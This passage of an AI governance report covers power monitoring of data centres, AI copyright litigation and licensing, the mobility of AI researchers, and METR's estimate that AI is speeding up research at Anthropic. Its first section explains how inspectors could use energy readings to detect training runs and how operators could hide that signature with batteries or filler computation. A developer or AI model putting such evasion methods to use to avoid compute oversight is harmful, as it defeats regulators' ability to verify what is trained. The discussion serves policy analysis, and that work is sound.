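Energy use also sets a rough limit on how much computation a site could have done. For a training run of a given size,

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{total FLOP} \times \text{power per chip}}{\text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved}}$$

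A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, at 1.65 kilowatts each and 30% of peak speed, uses about 154 gigawatt-hours. On Blackwell chips it could use about 88 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who knew which chips a site had, and saw that it had used only 10 gigawatt-hours, could be fairly confident that nobody had completed such a run there. Inspectors can also use meter readings to check what an owner reports. A site with 20,000 declared H100s should draw no more than about 33 megawatts, so a reading of 60 megawatts would be a good reason to send someone to count the chips.

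High consumption proves much less, because the same 200 megawatts could go to training a frontier model, answering users' questions, recommending videos or mining cryptocurrency. Training does cause some recognisable swings in power use, because the chips pause and resume together. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts when they trained Llama 3. Inference consists of many separate jobs, so its power use tends to be smoother and to vary with the time of day.

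Operators can disguise these patterns, and many will do so for innocent reasons. Batteries absorb the swings, and some developers run useless calculations during pauses to keep demand level. PJM plans to develop limits on how quickly large computing sites may change their demand. Such limits would protect the grid but also remove much of the variation an inspector might look for.

Small sites are a bigger problem. A data centre drawing just under 50 megawatts would fall outside FERC's suggested definition of a large load, yet it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months with H100s or two and a half months with Blackwell chips. A government could lower the limit to 5 megawatts, but it would then have to distinguish AI clusters from factories and hospitals. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as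 twenty homes, so no utility would notice them.

Power data work best alongside chip records and inspections. Chip records show what a site could do, and the power meter shows roughly how heavily the chips are being used. A government can establish what they are computing only with access to the site or its software. Sites with their own generators would have to report their power use separately, although their gas deliveries and exhaust heat would provide some evidence of it.

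### Costs, reliability and the AI race

These grid rules deal with who pays, who must wait for power and how to prevent outages. None makes access to electricity depend on what a model can do or whether its developer has tested it. PJM's newest proposal comes closest to regulating AI because it creates a "Large Computational Load" category for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. After the July incident, PJM wants these sites to stay connected through brief disturbances instead of all switching to their own generators at once. The rule would apply equally to frontier AI laboratories and photo-storage companies.

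Where American grid policy has an aim for AI, the aim is to speed it up. FERC presented its June orders partly as a way to help the country "lead the global AI race". According to Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*, Commissioner David Rosner had defended the co-location order in similar terms, writing that "saying no to innovation is not a winning strategy". The consumer advocates who wanted PJM to turn data centres away said that promoting AI was not PJM's job, but their concern was reliable and affordable electricity.

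Using the grid to govern AI would probably require new legislation. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination between customers, and FERC was already uneasy about treating data centres differently according to whether they brought their own power supply. A grid operator would find it much harder to justify refusing a laboratory over its safety practices. A state legislature could try to impose such a restriction, since states regulate retail electricity sales, but the laboratory could move to another state.

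Energy is of almost no use to the United States for holding back China, which is short of good chips rather than electricity, as Huawei's Horinger site shows. Small groups can also do a great deal of harm while using too little power for anyone to notice. Energy is more helpful for domestic oversight, because officials could use a registry of large sites and their power consumption to decide which companies to question, with little burden on anyone else.

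A government that wanted to slow all developers could refuse new grid connections for large data centres. This would have some effect at home, because many developers are already waiting for power. Some would respond by burning gas on site, and others would build in countries with spare electricity. To stop them from building abroad, the government would have to control where the chips go.

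## Data: copyright suits, licences and access

Data is easy to copy, so anyone who wants to withhold it has to prevent the copying or make developers pay afterwards. Publishers, authors and website owners do most of the withholding, and they rely on rules that governments set.

### Five kinds of data

Owners can withhold some kinds of training data much more easily than others:

| Kind of data | Who can withhold it | How | Main weakness |
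|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Website owners | Blocking crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically | Public archives already hold copies |
| Books and newspaper archives | Authors and publishers | Paywalls, licences, lawsuits | Pirate libraries and second-hand copies |
| Platform and user data | The platform | Account controls and paid access | Anyone can read public posts |
| Commissioned expert work | The developer that paid for it | Contracts and secrecy | Rivals can hire similar experts |
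| Synthetic data and practice tasks | The developer that made them | Keeping them on its own servers | Rivals with enough compute can make their own |

Web pages supply most of the text, and books add long, carefully edited prose. Practice tasks became important with reasoning models. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer needs a problem and a reliable way to mark answers, but not a written solution. Where a program can't do the marking, companies pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to write tasks and marking guides. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year.

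No leading laboratory publishes enough for anyone to rank these kinds of data with confidence. Web text and books are still necessary for the first stage of training, but every serious developer has a great deal of both. Expert work, practice tasks and users' conversations with a model probably account for more of the difference between developers in 2026. Epoch AI's finding that models kept improving while training compute barely grew, largely because of better data, is consistent with this. Copyright suits mostly concern web pages and books, so they affect the data that developers need in bulk more than the data that distinguishes them from competitors.

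### What American courts have decided

The American disputes depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which counts in its favour.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

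Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Some objected that this was too little, but the judge disagreed (TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026). American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the maximum would have been about $72 billion.

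The settlement changed how a developer should obtain books more than whether it may train on them. Judge Alsup's reasoning supports a company that buys a used copy and scans it, although his ruling does not bind other judges. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, as Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports, but it can keep the models.

Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Judge Alsup's ruling, but the reasoning was more favourable to authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. He thought training without permission will often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises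 the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. As of July 2026, a trial on other issues was still to come. Meta can rely on the ruling against these thirteen authors, but others can still sue with better evidence.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled the other way, against Ross Intelligence, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. It was the first American appeals decision on AI training and fair use, according to Law360. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. They based many of the questions on headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of points of law, and the case covered 2,243 of these headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves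 (2026) wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose.

The decision clearly bars a company from training on a rival's editorial work to build a substitute for it. Whether it applies to chatbots is less certain. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the ruling that Ross's AI generated no text of its own and that headnotes are less creative than novels. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, sees a wider threat to AI companies in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, called the ruling a disservice to the doctrine in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The Third Circuit's law applies in Delaware, where many AI companies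 are incorporated, so plaintiffs have a reason to sue there.

The largest test is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, which the newspaper filed in December 2023 and other publishers later joined. As of early November 2026, the judge had not decided whether either side could win without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works and want damages for each. At the ordinary legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion, although the court could treat many articles as parts of one work or find some ineligible.

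OpenAI replies that its models almost never reproduce articles. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000 (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). This estimate comes from one party's expert and measures what users received, which may be less than a determined user could extract. The publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article while answering a question, and they deny having given any implied permission (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not.

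The Justice Department sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times copyright suit, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The federal government has thus restricted chip sales while asking a court to keep data freely available.

More rulings will follow. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists 138 suits as of late August, up from 65 in the December 2025 edition. The law firm Morrison Foerster saw judges moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharply divided on other issues (*AI Trends for 2026*, 2026). Even a single judge can be hard to predict. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge first appeared open to the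 fair-use defence, but later in October 2026 called the company's arguments "slippery", according to separate Law360 reports.

### Whether a model contains what it learned from

European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. The question matters more to governments than fair use does, because if the weights contain copies, a court can stop a company from offering the model in the court's country, wherever it was trained.

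In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex (Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*). The court banned the infringing uses, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the damages for later (TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*). OpenAI appealed the following month (MME, 2026), so the ruling has not yet settled what developers may do.

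A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained its image generator in Britain. The judge held that the model's weights did not store copies of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over images that reproduced its watermark. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on the weights. Unless Getty wins that appeal, a developer can train abroad and offer the model in Britain with little copyright risk.

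The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case against the American music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from the London branch of a journalists' union, reports that the court claimed jurisdiction over training in the United States and applied American fair-use law to it. The court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. It compared a model to an MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

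### Opt-outs in Europe and free use in Japan

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Owners of works published online must opt out in machine-readable form. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, took the view that the exception generally covers training language models. His opinion, in a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google, does not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

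In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also describes some of his views on training as provisional. If the court follows his advice, developers will still lack a binding answer, though OpenAI's German appeal could eventually bring the issue back to the court. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges in the OpenAI case considered the text and data mining exception so clearly inapplicable to the memorised lyrics that they saw no need to ask the Court of Justice for guidance.

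He was stricter about retrieval. A chatbot provider may infringe publishers' rights if it gets around a paywall, or if an answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the bare facts. These rules limit how a company can present the news but leave much of what a model learns from an article unprotected.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, they must list the top 10% of web domains by volume of material copied, with a shorter list for small companies, and describe large public datasets, user data and synthetic data. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.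 Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

A summary lets officials see more about data than they can in most countries. But it does not list individual books or articles, so an author may still be unable to tell whether a developer used her work. A novelist also cannot attach an opt-out to pirated copies of her book, and an opt-out cannot retrieve anything a developer lawfully copied before the owner objected.

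Japan restricts developers less. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in them. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner, for instance by copying a database that the owner sells for the same kind of analysis. The exception also gives less protection to companies whose chatbots reproduce articles, and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in 2025.

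Japan has permissive rules on using data for training but no leading frontier developer, which suggests that chips, capital and skilled people matter more than permission to use data. A permissive country could still weaken stricter rules elsewhere by hosting training runs. The EU tries to prevent this by requiring a copyright policy for any model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

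### Licences and their prices

Many developers pay for data even though courts may let them take it for free. A licence can provide archives behind a paywall, a steady supply of new material in a convenient format, and permission to show excerpts. It also removes the risk of a lawsuit. Press reports and company statements give a rough idea of prices:

| Buyer and seller | Reported price |
|---|---|
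| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, shared with the author |
| Amazon and The New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

No developer could afford to license all its training data at the price of books. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, so $5,000 per book is nearly four cents per token, and the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost about $1.3 trillion. Most web pages would sell for far less, but finding and paying millions of owners would be expensive even if each asked for only a few cents.

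Critics of compulsory licensing argue that it would protect the richest companies. Google and OpenAI can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for licences, which a university or start-up could not afford. The leading developers also trained their earlier models before copyright owners began to charge, so the cost of a new rule would fall mainly on later entrants. A purely American rule might also help Chinese competitors, who could continue to copy without paying.

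Rights-holders reply that developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and that writers should not have to subsidise them. If chatbots replace visits to news sites, publishers will have less money to produce the articles that future models need. GEMA has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024 and complains that OpenAI pays its members nothing. The fee is a share of the provider's income, so a small company would pay much less than a large one.

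The critics make a persuasive case against large upfront fees and individual negotiations, but a less persuasive one against a collective licence that takes a percentage. Free use has not produced equal competition either, because it benefits companies in proportion to the compute they have. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which is more than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute in 2025. A small company that had made the same mistake would probably have gone bankrupt.

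A right to charge also helps only owners who can refuse access. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers have bargaining power, although no competition authority has found that they do. Many publishers depend on Google for readers and cannot risk disappearing from its search results.

### Blocking and charging crawlers

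Website owners can also try to stop the copying themselves. For decades they have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined the websites in C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that between 2023 and 2024, owners used robots.txt to completely restrict about 5% of the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

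Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025. It also tested a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the owner's price. If the crawler accepts, Cloudflare sends the page and bills the crawler's operator. This makes small payments practical without individual contracts, but only when operators identify their crawlers honestly. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, which Perplexity disputed.

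Blocking crawlers works best for new material. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been publishing free copies of web pages, now numbering in the billions, since long before the pages' owners worried about AI. A newspaper that blocks crawlers today can keep next year's reporting out of some models, but its old articles are still in archives.

Platforms have sued companies that copy their users' posts, with mixed results. In 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms of use did not stop the data company Bright Data from copying public pages while logged out. Another judge dismissed X's suit against the same company, partly because X was trying to control posts whose copyright belongs to its users. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had broken Reddit's terms of use. Platforms have much firmer control over private messages, viewing habits and other data that outsiders never see. Google can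 train on YouTube and xAI on X without asking a competitor for access.

### What courts and governments can still reach

Courts usually impose liability for copying too late to prevent it. OpenAI released several generations of models while the New York Times's copyright suit against it was pending. A large enough penalty may deter later developers, but companies competing to build a better model may treat it as another cost.

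A court can order a company to delete files, and American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete algorithms built with disputed data as well. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms developed with users' pictures. A similar order against a frontier laboratory would be far more costly, since the laboratory would have to retrain its model without the disputed data. The order would not remove copies of the data from anyone else's computers.

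Foreign developers are harder to reach through copyright suits. Disney is suing MiniMax, a Chinese company, in California. If Disney wins, MiniMax could find it difficult to do business in the United States, but an American court cannot easily inspect its servers or seize its assets in China. The Suno case suggests that a court can rule on training done abroad if the company wants local customers, but a military laboratory that offers nothing to the public would have no customers to lose.

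Governments have more power over data that has never been public. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted many transactions that would give China and several other countries bulk personal data about Americans. It covers human genomic data on as few as 100 people. The rule is meant to prevent spying and blackmail. Officials could use the same approach for unpublished laboratory results that would help train a dangerous biological model, but not for the open web.

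### Whether data will run out

The supply of human writing might limit developers even if no owner refused to share it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated training on the same text. The plausible range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing.

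How soon this happens depends on how a developer divides its compute. With $D$ tokens and $r$ tokens for each active parameter, the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's model gives

$$\text{FLOP} = \frac{6D^2}{r}$$

The Chinchilla scaling laws suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's training compute. V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, which means the model takes less compute to run. A larger model trained at V4-Pro's ratio would use up the 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice Grok 4's total.

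A developer that ran short of text could therefore activate more parameters for each token, using extra compute to get more from the same data. Limits on chips would make this harder. Developers can also train on images and video, but nobody knows how far these can replace text.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether data will hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that warn of a shortage of high-quality data. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most improvements in methods let developers get more from the same data, so a shortage need not develop.

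Synthetic data eases the problem in some fields. Models can rewrite existing text, explain it in different ways or generate new exercises. In experiments, a series of models, each trained only on the previous one's output, gradually lost rare information and became less accurate. Later work found that keeping the original human data in the training data largely prevents this. Generated exercises are even safer to use when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. In medicine or chemistry, checking an answer may require a clinical trial or a laboratory experiment, so developers still depend on experts and slow measurements. Some companies also train on the answers of a rival's model, which saves them part of this work.

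General text is unlikely to become a chokepoint that a government could use, because too many people already have copies and developers can partly replace missing text with compute. Specialised data could become a chokepoint in a narrow field where a few institutions hold all the good measurements and collecting more takes years.

This narrow kind of control may be most useful for keeping dangerous abilities from small groups. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that analyses and designs DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, which made the model worse at working with such viruses. But the genomes were in public databases, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model on viruses that infect humans.

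## Talent: hiring, migration and the automation of research

Unlike a copied dataset, which a developer can keep using for years, a researcher can resign at any time and take what she knows to a competitor or another country. Governments mostly compete for researchers, but China and the United States have also tried to stop them from helping the other side.

### What people know that papers leave out

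DeepSeek's engineers published their fixes for unstable training runs, but the experience they gained from finding those fixes stayed with the team. Researchers also develop judgement, often called research taste, about which ideas deserve an experiment. Most research compute goes to experiments, so good taste reduces the number of chips a team needs. A team whose ideas work one time in five finds twice as many useful methods with the same cluster as a team whose ideas work one time in ten.

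Papers teach little of this practical knowledge because authors seldom describe failed experiments. A company that wants it usually hires someone who has it. Companies with chips can hire more easily because researchers want to test their ideas, and Epoch AI notes that many leave universities for companies with more compute. Export controls on chips may therefore also make a rival's laboratories less attractive to researchers.

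### How many researchers there are and where they work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute. A single laboratory needs far fewer. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, counted 223 authors on five DeepSeek papers in 2025. A group that small is easy to monitor, but its size also means that a rival state needs to find only a few hundred good people.

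The best-known figures on where researchers come from are in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the think tank MacroPolo. It followed authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field:

| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
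| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022, at least two-fifths of the Chinese-educated researchers were working abroad. This estimate assumes that everyone working in China had studied there; if some had not, the share abroad was higher. The United States did better among the top 2%, employing 57% of them to China's 12%. These figures are four years old, and a conference count misses researchers whose employers no longer let them publish, as is now the case for much of the staff at the leading American laboratories.

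Most leading Chinese researchers who reach the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. But DeepSeek did not depend on researchers returning from the United States. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could establish, more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Closing American universities to Chinese students would have deprived DeepSeek of some of its staff, but not most of them.

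### Attracting people

A government that wants more researchers can offer visas. The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B. On 19 September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Immigration officials later said it did not cover people already in the United States who were changing their status, such as foreign students who had just finished a degree.

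The H-1B fee is a modest expense for a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so the fee adds less than 10% to the cost of employing one for the visa's first three years. For a university that pays a postdoctoral researcher $70,000 a year, it adds almost half over the same period. The strongest candidates can also avoid the fee by applying for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. A separate rule that took effect in February 2026 favours rich laboratories by giving the best-paid applicants more entries in the H-1B lottery. Together, the fee and the lottery rule probably have little effect on whether established researchers can join OpenAI, but a larger effect on whether beginners can get the positions where they would have trained.

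An older study by the economist Britta Glennon suggests that American multinationals hire more people abroad when they cannot get the H-1B visas they want. For each visa they lost, they hired about 0.4 more people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Much of this hiring was in Canada, India and China. A restriction meant to protect American jobs thus moved some research to China, the country American policy was trying to stay ahead of.

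Since October 2025, China's K visa has let young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. An earlier scheme, Young Thousand Talents, offered scientists abroad money and laboratories if they moved to China. Dongbo Shi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that it attracted good scientists but mostly not the very best. Those who came published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and staff. This kind of recruitment seems to work when it gives scientists the means to do their research.

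Pay also matters, but it is hard to compare between countries. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year, or $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay around twice as much even after accounting for purchasing power. However, the dollar figures look like conversions at the market exchange rate. At the World Bank's purchasing-power rate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, DeepSeek's range would be $200,000 to $400,000, which is about what the American companies pay. The gap may therefore disappear for a researcher who plans to live in Hangzhou, but it is large for one who wants to save dollars.

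Pay at the top is far higher than this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even so, people are cheap compared with chips. If all 5,000 technical staff in Scher and colleagues' estimate earned a junior salary, they would cost $1.75 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic alone spent on research and training compute in 2025. The real total is higher because senior staff earn much more. A determined state could still afford a good team, but it would have more trouble getting that team enough chips.

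### Keeping people from a rival

Recruiting a researcher requires only her consent, and it also makes her unavailable to everyone else. Keeping her from a rival by any other means requires overriding her wishes, and democracies have few lawful ways to do that.

China has more power to keep its researchers at home. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* later reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Nobody outside China can measure how many people these restrictions have kept in the country. They also give Chinese students in California a reason not to return, and may make some engineers hesitate to join a laboratory the government considers important.

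The closest American equivalent concerns chips. The export controls of October 2022 barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. American equipment companies pulled their engineers out of Chinese plants within days. The rule could have forced Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, to choose between his American citizenship and his company. He has since become a Chinese citizen again, giving up his American citizenship, and stayed with the company. No similar rule generally stops an American from joining a Chinese AI laboratory, unless the work supports weapons or military intelligence.

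The export rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States reach further in principle, although permanent residents are exempt. A Chinese engineer at Nvidia may need a licence to work on some chip designs, but a Chinese researcher at OpenAI generally does not need one to learn an unpublished training method, because such methods are not on the control list. Adding them would be disruptive, because laboratories would have to exclude some of their best people from their most important work or wait for licences. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States, although many of them have since become residents or citizens.

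Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal bar. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative looked for economic espionage, partly among university scientists. According to a Stanford summary of work by Yu Xie and colleagues, departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after it began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better Chinese salaries probably account for some of the increase. In a starker case, American officials stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his security clearance in 1950, kept him from leaving for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the missile programme.

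Researchers are fairly easy to find but very hard to keep from rivals. Headcount is a poor measure of their value, since one person with the right idea may matter more than a hundred others. When an attempt to stop a researcher from joining a rival fails, the rival gains someone who resents the attempt.

### Non-competes and trade secrets

Employers can use non-compete clauses to stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some departing staff on paid leave for up to a year. If Shlegeris is right that private information gives about two and a half months' foresight, a year is long enough for most of what those staff know to become outdated.

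Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when legislators repealed an old statute. Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. In later work they found that non-competes also led inventors to move to states that do not enforce them, and that the most productive inventors were the most likely to leave. The federal government could override California's ban on non-competes to slow the spread of methods, but this would also slow the exchange between American laboratories, and a Chinese laboratory could ignore the clauses.

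Trade-secret law forbids taking documents and specific secrets but leaves people free to use their general skill. The most serious AI case so far involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Between 2022 and 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them. Google began to investigate only in late 2023, long after the first uploads. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The conviction may deter other engineers, but it could not recover anything he had already passed on.

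Disputes between laboratories are harder to win. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired away engineers to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because it described the departing engineers' actions but not OpenAI's. Hiring a rival's staff is legal, and a company has to prove more than that its former employees knew useful things.

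### Is AI making researchers less scarce?

All of this assumes that a laboratory needs many skilled people. The strongest evidence that this is changing comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, which suggests how small this field is.

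METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up on well-specified tasks were 1.3-fold or threefold. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

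Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that could speed up other developers. The public part of the case also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Different choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

The numbers have another possible explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, asks why Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 should not be the same jump arriving later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed at that point, and its reasons for crediting AI with most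 of what has happened since are redacted. One piece of public evidence supports METR's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump followed by ordinary progress could fit the released models alone, but does not fit once the unreleased models are included.

If METR is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but not on this project. Capabilities grow through better methods, at a rate $s$, and through more training compute, at a rate $c$. To double the total while compute grows as before, methods have to improve at a new rate

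$$s' = 2(s + c) - c = 2s + c$$

If the two rates were equal initially, methods now have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or ninefold. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues based their September estimate on reports of a fourfold speed-up, and thought even that was too high.

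Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to holding experimental compute fixed. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This does not contradict METR's finding about compute, which concerned training models, not the experiments behind them.

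### What the models cannot yet do alone

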